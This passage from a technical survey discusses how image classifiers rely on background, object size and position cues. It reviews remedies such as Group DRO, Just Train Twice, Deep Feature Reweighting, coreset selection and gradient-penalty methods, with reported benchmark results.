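A random background may carry a strong cue for another category or almost none, so Fatima and colleagues made a harder version with deliberately misleading backgrounds. For the objects, they chose nine dog breeds and the box turtle, which ConvNeXt-Base seldom recognised once the animal was removed. The backgrounds came from categories that the model often recognised without the object, such as snorkel, canoe, volleyball and geyser. They paired each animal category with a single background category.

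Accuracy on centred 112-pixel animals fell from 83.2% on their own backgrounds to 45.4% on the misleading ones. This was a loss of 38 points, compared with 12 for random backgrounds in the main test. At 56 pixels, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 8.2%. When the 56-pixel animals were in the corner of a misleading background, ConvNeXt-Base recognised only 1% of them, and the other four networks recognised none.

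Position also mattered more on misleading backgrounds. Moving a 112-pixel animal to the corner lowered ConvNeXt-Base's score by 3 points on the animal's own background and by 28 points on a misleading one. This fits the idea that a classifier adds up evidence from object and background. Losing a little of the object's evidence would then change more answers when the two are nearly balanced than when the object's evidence far outweighs the background's. CoAtNet was an exception, scoring slightly higher with the animal in the corner (23.0%) than in the centre (18.2%).

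### Too small to see, or drowned out?

The failures on small objects in the pasted pictures have two possible explanations. Shrinking an object from 112 to 56 pixels across removes three-quarters of its pixels, so the network may no longer be able to recognise it. Or the network may still be able to recognise the object but give the background too much weight.

Centred 56-pixel objects scored about 60% on their own backgrounds and 20% on random ones. Testing them on a neutral background, with no cue for any category, would help to show how much of this gap comes from help by their own backgrounds and how much from harm by the random ones. A score of 20% on the neutral background would mean the gap was entirely due to help, and a score of 60% would mean it was entirely due to harm. Fatima and colleagues didn't include a neutral background, so the main test can't show how much each effect contributed.

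ConvNeXt-Base seldom recognised the ten animals in the misleading-background test from their original backgrounds alone, so those backgrounds should be close to neutral. It still recognised the animals 57.4% of the time at 56 pixels, so most were not too small to see. The fall to 8.2% on misleading backgrounds must then be mainly harm from the new backgrounds. Some doubt remains, because a background can help without identifying the animal, as when a sofa suggests a dog but not its breed, and ten categories are a small and unusual sample.

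When Fatima and colleagues further trained ResNet-50 on an equal mix of all twelve combinations, its accuracy on centred 56-pixel objects against random backgrounds rose from 12% to 55%. A 56-pixel copy therefore contains enough detail for the network to classify many more objects correctly than it originally did. But the retrained network reached 75% at 112 pixels, so lost detail probably still accounts for some of the errors at 56 pixels. The retrained network may also have learned to look for the pasted rectangle, which no real photograph would contain.

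### Problems with pasted boxes

Pasting each object as a rectangle is a weakness of the whole design. The rectangle has sharp edges, and resizing every box to a square squashes long objects such as skis. These defects occur on both kinds of background, so they partly cancel out when we compare the two, but a patch of snow has a much more visible edge on a kitchen floor than on other snow. Together, cutting, shrinking and pasting seem to reduce accuracy only modestly for the largest objects. ConvNeXt-Base scored 79.8% on centred 112-pixel objects with their own backgrounds, six points below its score on untouched photographs.

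The box also includes some of the original background. A pasted ski still has snow around it, for example, so the test may underestimate how much the network depends on that cue. Fatima and colleagues also tried cutting along the object's outline. Accuracy was lower in almost every condition, which they attribute mainly to poor masks for small and thin objects such as insects. For ConvNeXt-Base, a random background then lowered accuracy by 25 points at 112 pixels, twice as much as with boxes, so the background left inside the boxes may have been helping it. For CoAtNet, however, the drop was about 27 points with either method.

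Some backgrounds also still contain objects. The researchers didn't remove any that the annotators missed, and they left other objects in the scene. To check the annotations, Fatima and colleagues compared the boxes in the validation set with those from an automatic detector. The average overlap was 0.87, though it was below 0.8 in 139 categories. Missed objects are therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as 39 points.

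Finally, the researchers tested only the top-right corner, which may be unusual, for instance because photographs often show sky there. Testing one corner also can't show whether accuracy falls gradually towards the edge or suddenly at the border.

### Many more sizes and positions

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) introduced SI-Score, an earlier dataset that fills some of these gaps. It consists of 614 objects from 62 categories, pasted onto photographs of nature. The objects are cut out along their outlines. The dataset excludes partly hidden objects and backgrounds with a prominent object, such as a single animal. These backgrounds are closer to neutral than random ImageNet photographs, although a lake or a forest can still suggest a category.

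In the size test, the object sat in the centre and covered from 1% to 100% of the picture. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each network's best result at any size. Both networks were pretrained on 1.3 million pictures. The second, ResNet-101x3, is deeper than the first and three times as wide.

| Object's share of the picture | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.7% | 47.3% |
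| 20% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 87.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

On SI-Score, ResNet-50 was half as accurate on objects that filled a tenth of the frame as on objects that filled half of it, which is the average share in ImageNet. Small objects therefore cause many errors even when no other object competes for the label, so misleading backgrounds can't explain all of the drops in accuracy on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. SI-Score can't separate the effect of lost detail from that of an unfamiliar size, because its small objects also have fewer pixels, unlike the handwritten digits used by Pawlowski and colleagues.

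Training on more pictures, up to 13 million, made accuracy more even across object sizes, and objects covering 10% to 20% of the picture gained the most. This suggests that missing detail is only part of the problem, because otherwise the extra pictures should have helped small objects much less.

The position test used objects that covered 20% of the picture, centred on each of 441 grid points. Accuracy was lower in the outer regions, and more training data narrowed that gap too. Near the border, as little as a quarter of the object was inside the frame, so some of the loss came from cutting the object off. But the results were similar when Djolonga and colleagues left out objects that were less than 75% visible. Together with the results for the top right corner in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, where the whole object was visible, this is good evidence that position itself affects accuracy.

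In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) used the same pictures to compare vision transformers with ResNets of similar ImageNet accuracy. Relative to each model's accuracy at its best position, the transformers did much better than the ResNets when objects were near the edges. They suggest that the ResNets suffer from zero padding at the border, which standard vision transformers don't have. They also used a finer grid to look for dips in accuracy where an object straddled the transformer's patches, and found none.

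This appears to conflict with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, where two transformers, Hiera and MViTv2, lost more accuracy in the corner than ResNet-50 did. But unlike the standard design, these two process the picture at several scales, and the training and backgrounds differed as well. Even a small design choice can matter. Yung and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how they rescale features between layers. The version with group normalisation was better on small objects and less sensitive to position, while the version with batch normalisation was better on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. It is therefore not safe to assume that transformers generally handle corners better.

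SI-Score's pictures are also artificial. Yung and colleagues reply that other researchers have trained very good segmentation models on pictures with pasted objects, and that they compare models with each other rather than rely on absolute scores. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between networks, but a weaker one of the drop in accuracy from large to small objects, because the edge of a cut-out makes up a larger share of a small object.

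### Small objects in unedited photographs

If the size effect came only from pasting, it would disappear in ordinary photographs. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, make it possible to check. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same category. From a list of sixteen factors, they marked how the photograph differed, for example in its background or in having a smaller object. The typical pictures were those that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

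error ratio = error rate on pictures with the factor / error rate on all pictures

If a network is wrong on 20% of all pictures, a ratio of 1.5 for small objects means it is wrong on 30% of the pictures in which the object is unusually small. In repeated training runs of ResNet-50, the ratio for smaller objects was roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The ratio varied between kinds of object, and for a vision transformer it was 2.7 for birds and 2.3 for non-wheeled vehicles. The 2,200 models in the study made similar kinds of mistakes despite differences in design and training method.

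Pasting alone therefore doesn't explain the size effect, but the ratio doesn't show why small objects are harder to classify. ImageNet's labels are also less reliable on the pictures that networks find difficult. If a photograph shows a small labelled object next to a large unlabelled one, a network that names the large one is marked wrong even if it didn't rely on a shortcut.

The ratio for unusual backgrounds was only slightly above 1, but this is weak evidence against the pasted tests. Annotators marked the background as different in 35,467 of the 50,000 photographs, and most of these differences must be harmless, such as another patch of forest behind the same kind of bird. We therefore can't learn much from this result about how networks respond when the background suggests the wrong label. ImageNet-X also can't isolate the effect of position, because its "pose" factor covers both the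 object's pose and its place in the frame.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested random cropping by training ResNet-50 many times, allowing crops as small as 8% of the photograph in some runs and turning cropping off in others. Stronger cropping made the network relatively worse on small objects and unusual backgrounds. This supports the suspicion that crops without the object strengthen the link between background and label. But the ratio measures where the errors fall, so the number of errors on small objects may still have gone down.

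### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Spurious features also occur in medical images that nobody has edited. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, often appears on an X-ray only as a thin line near the edge of the lung. Doctors may treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is usually easy to see on later X-rays. The drain is a spurious feature because it shows that doctors have already found the collapse, not that the lung is still collapsed.

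In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. They divided the X-rays of collapsed lungs into those with a drain and those without, and measured the network's AUC for each group. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen X-ray without a collapsed lung. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

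The size of the pneumothorax may explain part of this gap. Doctors often leave small ones to heal by themselves, so the collapsed lungs without drains may also have been harder to see. Testing the network on X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung would separate this explanation from reliance on the drain, since a network that relies on the drain should give false alarms there. Either way, the network did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

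## Remedies that reweight the training examples

Ordinary training gives every picture the same weight, so the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set contribute only 1.2% of the average penalty at the start of training. Reweighting methods leave the pictures unchanged but give the rare ones more weight.

The simplest method is to balance the groups. Subsampling keeps 56 pictures from each of the four groups, 224 in all, and discards the other 4,571. Balanced sampling keeps everything but draws from each group equally often, so the network sees each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. In the two-feature example, balancing changes the spurious gradient to

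spurious gradient = 0.5 × r_maj − 0.5 × r_min

Both errors start at 0.5, so this gradient is zero and the spurious weight never changes. The classifier gets every picture right after one step, whereas ordinary training took about 600.

A real network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, and balanced sampling makes this easier because it repeats them so often. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested balanced sampling on a toy problem with a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. It worked only if they stopped training at the right moment.

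### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, adjusts the weights of the groups during training. Its objective is to make the penalty on the worst group as small as possible:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_m

Here L_g is the average penalty on the training pictures in group g, and m is the number of groups. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and then divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again. It then adjusts the network to reduce q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m.

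The table shows one update with η = 0.1 for two groups that start with equal weights. The network does well where the background matches the bird and badly where it conflicts.

| Group | Old weight | Penalty | Multiplier | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching background | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.510 | 0.455 |
| Conflicting background | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.611 | 0.545 |

If the penalties stayed the same, the conflicting group would have 86% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, that group's penalty falls as the network learns from its examples. Once the penalty drops below the other group's, the weight starts to move back.

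Group DRO adjusts the weight of each group during training, whereas balancing sets the weights in advance from the group sizes. The difference matters when one group is harder than the others. On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with balanced sampling and 77.7% with Group DRO. On Waterbirds the figures were 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4%, so balancing alone produced most of the gain. They also proved that some set of fixed weights can always match Group DRO when the penalty is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the network's settings. The penalty isn't convex for neural networks, and they constructed a case where no fixed weights match Group DRO.

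Group DRO also needs strong regularisation. With standard settings, the network fits every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so all the group penalties are close to zero and the weights have almost no effect. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the test pictures was then 76.9%. When the researchers raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, Group DRO reached 84.6%, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. With weight decay this strong, the network can't fit every training picture. Ordinary training leaves the minority poorly fitted, as it did in the two-feature example with weight decay, while Group DRO's weights prevent this.

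With strong weight decay, accuracy still fell from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's penalty, where n_g is the number of pictures in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

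The main drawback of Group DRO is that every training picture needs a group label. For ordinary photographs, somebody has to identify the spurious cue first and then check every picture for it.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to find the minority pictures without group labels. A network that relies on the background will get many waterbirds on land wrong, so its mistakes indicate which pictures need more weight. The method, JTT for short, has four steps:

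1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data, T.
2. Collect the training pictures that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each picture from the error set appears λ times and every other picture once.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.

The second network therefore minimises

λ × (total penalty on the error set) + (total penalty on all other pictures)

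The first network has to train for the right number of passes, T. After too few it makes all kinds of mistakes, and after too many it has memorised the minority examples and makes hardly any. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well.

JTT reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Group DRO. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that more than half of the error set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. They suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in training. When they left these pictures out of the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the two labels rather than from correcting for backgrounds. Swapping each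 picture in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the choice of individual pictures hardly matters.

JTT also needs group labels for the validation pictures, because Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on those pictures. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst group scored 62.5%, about ten points below ordinary training with well-chosen settings. A tenth of the validation pictures, 119 in all, was enough for JTT to reach 86.9%, but with half that number it fell to 76.0%.

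### Deep Feature Reweighting

Both of these methods retrain the whole network, on the assumption that ordinary training has taught it the wrong things. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue instead that the network has usually learned good features for the object, but its last layer gives too much weight to features of the background.

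They tested this by training ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

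The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it does very badly on such images. Yet it recognises birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on those images. The score for a complete picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is direct evidence, at least on Waterbirds, that a network adds up the evidence from object and background.

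Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) follows from this result. After ordinary training, the researchers take a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, run them through the network, and save the 2,048 features that reach the last layer. They discard the last layer and fit a new one to the saved features by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, and its strength is the only setting to tune. They fit the layer ten times, using different balanced subsets, and average the weights.

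DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% when the balanced set came from the validation pictures, and to 90.2% when it came from the training pictures. The training pictures probably gave a smaller gain because the network had partly memorised them, so their features were no longer typical. DFR needs group labels only for the balanced set, and it works even when the original network is poor. Across eight ways of training that network, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it.

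The method also works outside the two-class bird task. On ImageNet-9, the nine-category background test, an ImageNet-trained network with a refitted last layer scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Both scores improved when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on pictures with random backgrounds instead. When they included the original photographs in the refitting data too, accuracy on those photographs fell only slightly.

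### Where the core features come from

The claim that "ordinary training" learns the core features needs a qualification, because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which has its own bird categories. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%, about four points less than with both. A network trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights reached 53.9%. Most of the useful features for birds therefore came from ImageNet, and the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures were too few to learn them from scratch. But pretraining isn't always necessary, since DFR reached 85.0% without it on the hair-colour task, which has over 160,000 training photographs.

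Training a new last layer also helps little when the spurious cue is both very simple and completely reliable. The researchers showed this with Shah and colleagues' images of digits stacked with vehicles, using the vehicle as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer did about as well as one using features from a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. The original network had learned almost nothing about vehicles, and a new last layer could not make up for that.

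### Comparisons with plain balancing

Published gains for these methods depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. For every method, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation images. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

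| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 |
| Balanced sampling of labels | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Balanced sampling of groups | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling of groups | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

JTT's 14-point gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds shrinks to 0.1 points. Group DRO is no better than subsampling on Waterbirds, and its lead of about a point on hair colour is within the variation between runs. It has a clear lead only on MultiNLI, of more than eight points. Subsampling uses less than 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures, and over four datasets it trains about seven times as fast as Group DRO.

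Ordinary training scored 85.5% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, compared with 60% to 75% in most others. Much of the difference probably comes from their choosing settings by worst-group accuracy. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points on average over the four datasets. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training it.

DFR wasn't part of that comparison. With training pictures alone it reached 90.2%, which is within about a standard deviation of the 89.1% for subsampling. The 92.9% is a larger gain, but DFR used the validation pictures for training as well as tuning, which the other methods didn't. There is good evidence that some form of balancing helps on Waterbirds, but much weaker evidence that the more elaborate methods improve on it there. DFR's practical advantage is that it needs little compute or tuning.

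### Training without counterexamples

All of these methods assume that the training data include some pictures in which the background points to the wrong label. In a 2026 comparison that tested their own background-swapping method, Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds with and without its 240 pictures of this kind (the minority groups), and measured worst-group accuracy.

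| Method | ResNet-50, with minority | ResNet-50, without | Transformer, with minority | Transformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |

The two remedies help both networks only when the training set includes minority pictures. Without those pictures, they do worse than ordinary training on ResNet-50 and make no real difference on the transformer.

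Reweighting can't make up for an empty group, because there are no pictures in it to weight. If the training set has only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, Group DRO minimises the worse of two penalties, and a network that uses only the background can make both very small. For DFR, a "balanced" set would contain equal numbers from these two groups. Every picture with water would still show a waterbird, so nothing in the set would push the new last layer to put less weight on water. JTT, which the comparison left out, should fail in the same way, because its first network can't misclassify pictures that aren't in the training set.

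It is less clear why DFR did so much worse than ordinary training on ResNet-50. Its usual penalty favours a few strong features, and without counterexamples the strongest may well be background features. The order of these low scores could also partly result from tuning, because Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings with minority pictures present and reused them when those pictures were absent. They also used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may be why Group DRO scored 82.2% with minority pictures, compared with 91.4% in the original study.

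Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without minority pictures, and DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. This seems to contradict the earlier result for DFR, but their balanced set for training the new last layer included minority pictures. A pretrained network can thus have good features for birds without training on counterexamples, but the last layer needs counterexamples to learn which features to use. Very few may be enough, since the smallest group in the training set has only 56 pictures.

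Reweighting doesn't help much when the training set contains the wrong kind of counterexamples. The Spawrious dataset has four dog breeds and six backgrounds. In its "one-to-one" tests, each breed has its own background in 90% of training pictures, and all four share another background in the remaining 10%. The shared background gives no clue to the breed, and Group DRO beat ordinary training at all three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, it scored 54.9% and ordinary training scored 34.5%. In the "many-to-many" tests, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another, and the pairs swap places at test time, so the training pictures include none of the combinations in the test. Roder and Schweighofer found that Group DRO and DFR both did worse than ordinary training at every level of these tests. At the hardest level, ordinary training scored 51.3%, Group DRO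 47.1% and DFR 39.1%.

### Small and off-centre objects

Small objects are another reason to doubt last-layer retraining, because average pooling mixes the features of a 56-pixel snorkel with those of the surrounding water before they reach the last layer. A new last layer can give a feature more weight, but this increases the water's contribution by the same factor. It can't pick out the part of the image with the snorkel. If the object left no clear trace in the averages, only changing the earlier layers can help.

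Fatima and colleagues tested these methods on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, their dataset of ImageNet objects pasted at three sizes and two positions onto their own or random backgrounds. They classed 84- and 112-pixel objects on their own backgrounds as easy, 56- and 84-pixel objects on random backgrounds as hard, and the other four of the twelve combinations as medium. To imitate ImageNet, where large objects on familiar backgrounds are common, they made 80% of the training pictures easy. Each category had 80 pictures from each easy combination and 10 from each of the others.

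All methods started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The table shows average accuracy within each level of difficulty. The last row shows the average of the figures for individual combinations after fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples from all twelve combinations.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| ERM fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
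| JTT | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| ERM fine-tuning, equal numbers | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement on hard pictures came from ordinary fine-tuning on a set that included a few of them. DFR added only 2.2 points and lost about as much on easy pictures. On Waterbirds, it added 18. Balanced fine-tuning, which can change the earlier layers too, did better than DFR at every level. It also reduced the gap between easy and hard pictures from 17 points to 13.

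We would expect this pattern if small objects leave weak features, but it doesn't prove that they do. The new last layer had to separate 1,000 categories with 20 pictures per combination in each category, and more pictures might have helped. The network had also learned from some hard cases during fine-tuning, so the old last layer may have had fewer faults to correct. Refitting the last layer on pictures of small objects against plain grey would test more directly how much information about the object the features still contain.

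JTT made things worse at every level. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the repeated pictures made the task too difficult to learn. Another likely cause is the number of categories. With 1,000 of them, the first network makes mistakes for many reasons besides the background, such as two breeds of dog looking alike, so the error set is a poor guide to which pictures have misleading backgrounds.

Balanced fine-tuning removed most of ResNet-50's dependence on background and position, at least for pictures pasted in the same way as the training set, but only part of the effect of object size. Moving a centred 56-pixel object from its own background to a random one lowered accuracy by 34 points before fine-tuning and by 8 points afterwards. Position then made almost no difference, with accuracy for 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds at 54.6% in the centre and 54.5% in the corner. Small objects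 remained harder even on their own backgrounds, where accuracy was 62.3% for centred 56-pixel objects and 77.2% for centred 112-pixel ones.

### Choosing which pictures to keep

Developers increasingly save computing time by training on a selected part of a large dataset, called a coreset. Selecting a coreset also changes the balance between groups, intentionally or not. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied this effect on ten datasets with known spurious cues.

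Most selection methods first score each picture for difficulty. A common score, EL2N, is the distance between the right answer and the probabilities predicted by a network trained on the full dataset. With two categories, a picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.95 scores 0.07, and one whose correct label gets 0.05 scores 1.34. If the network relies on the background, birds on the wrong background get high scores, for the same reason that they end up in JTT's error set.

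Training on 40% of the Waterbirds pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.2% when the pictures were chosen at random, 30.2% when they were the easiest by EL2N score, and 74.6% when they were the hardest. A random selection with the groups balanced as far as their sizes allowed reached 83.3%, but balancing requires group labels. Some selections of 10% of the pictures gave similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

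Keeping the hardest pictures doesn't always work best. On the hair-colour task the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest pictures and 79.0% for the easiest. On Waterbirds the advantage held only when the selection was larger than about a tenth of the data. Smaller selections of the hardest pictures gave poor worst-group accuracy even though they were the best balanced between groups. To separate difficulty from balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of pictures from each group and varied only which ones they chose. The hardest pictures in each group did worse than random ones. Very hard pictures include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, and Waterbirds has three mislabelled species. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved the results for selections of 2% and 5%.

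Other scores measure how far a picture's features lie from the centre of its category or of a cluster of similar pictures. On the more realistic datasets, these scores identified minority pictures hardly better than chance, so they were less likely to worsen the imbalance but also unlikely to correct it.

The study did not group images by the size or position of the object. ImageNet classifiers make about one and a half times as many errors on pictures with unusually small objects, so a rule that keeps the easiest pictures would probably also discard many of these. A network trained on the remaining pictures would have even fewer small objects to learn from.

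## Remedies that tell the classifier where the object is

Reweighting changes how much each picture counts in training, but the network still learns from labels alone. Other methods add the object's location to the training data, usually as a mask, and discourage the network from using the rest of the picture. The trained classifier doesn't need a mask to label new pictures.

### Right for the Right Reasons

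Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from the input gradient, which measures how fast a network's output changes when one pixel value changes slightly. If brightening a patch of water changes the output, the network is using the water. They add a penalty on this sensitivity to the ordinary loss:

loss = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂(log p_n1 + … + log p_nK)/∂x_nd]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

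The first term is the classification penalty, summed over the training pictures. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if somebody marked pixel value d of picture n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_n1 to p_nK are the network's probabilities for the K categories. A marked pixel value adds to the loss whenever the output is sensitive to it. The third term is weight decay on the network's weights θᵢ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

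The logarithms keep the penalty from vanishing as the network becomes confident, which is probably why the logarithmic version worked best in practice. With two categories, the derivative in the second term equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the score, where p is the probability of the first category. At p = 0.95, its size is 0.9 times the slope of the score. The slope of p itself would be only p(1 − p) = 0.0475 times the slope of the score, so a network could avoid most of a penalty on p by becoming more confident.

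Ross and colleagues don't reward sensitivity to the object, because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. A developer can't choose λ₁ by accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, because they contain the same misleading cue as the training pictures. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size.

One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in testing it was random. A small network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network scored about 96% on the test pictures, the same as on normal digits.

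The method doesn't need a mask for every picture, since a picture without one adds nothing to the second term. In a toy task with two equally good rules, networks always learned the same one. Marking the pixels for that rule in about 5% of the pictures made them learn the other rule. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 marked pictures (0.2% of the data) were enough.

### Satisfying the penalty while keeping the cue

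In a linear classifier, the slope of the score with respect to the background is the same everywhere, so pushing it to zero removes the background's influence. A neural network has more freedom. Suppose b is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the background adds this amount to the score for "waterbird":

2.94 × (1.5b − 0.5b³)

The slope is 4.41 × (1 − b²), which is zero at both +1 and −1. The gradient penalty is therefore zero on every training picture, yet changing land to water still raises the score by 5.88. The penalty only limits how much the score responds to small changes in the background, and putting a waterbird on land changes the background completely.

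In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in a small network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was vertical at the training points but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved, for a simpler type of model, that the penalty works everywhere only if the model is very smooth. But in the earlier two-feature example, weight decay, which also smooths the model, suppressed the weak core feature more than the strong spurious one.

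Their alternative is to change the irrelevant pixels during training and still require the right answer. The changes can be random, or an algorithm can search within a fixed limit for the most harmful change. For small networks, one can also calculate bounds on the output that hold for every change within the limit. Combining such training with the gradient penalty cut error rates by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

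A corrected saliency map is weak evidence that any of these methods has worked. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, a box in the lower left or lower right corner indicated the answer, and in the test pictures it was on the opposite side. An ordinary network got every test picture wrong. A network trained on pictures with everything but the crosses scrambled did well, although its saliency maps still highlighted the box. The gradient penalty kept networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best accuracy.

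On this artificial task, networks whose maps matched the masks better were also more accurate. Viviano and colleagues found no strong link of this kind on medical scans where the disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the scan. Training with the experts' masks still helped when the correlation changed. One reason for the weak link may be that some cues have no location. A scanner can change the contrast of the whole image, including the diseased area, and no mask can separate that change from the disease.

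### Core Risk Minimisation

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied both ideas, noise and a gradient penalty, to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Core Risk Minimisation (CoRM) trains the network to give the right label when noise covers everything except the object:

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + z × (1 − c)), y)

The mask c is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and z is random noise drawn separately for each pixel. If there is no mask, c is 1 everywhere and the method becomes ordinary training. This is deliberate, because context can be useful when the object is hard to see. For example, a bright flame can hide a matchstick but is still good evidence that there is one.

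The researchers draw one noise pattern for each picture and leave the noise out of about half the batches, because adding it to every batch lowered accuracy on clean pictures. They also add a saliency penalty, the squared gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels outside the object. The table shows results for ResNet-50, averaged over four training runs.

| Training | Clean pictures | Noise on background | Noise on object |
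|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Random noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Saliency penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

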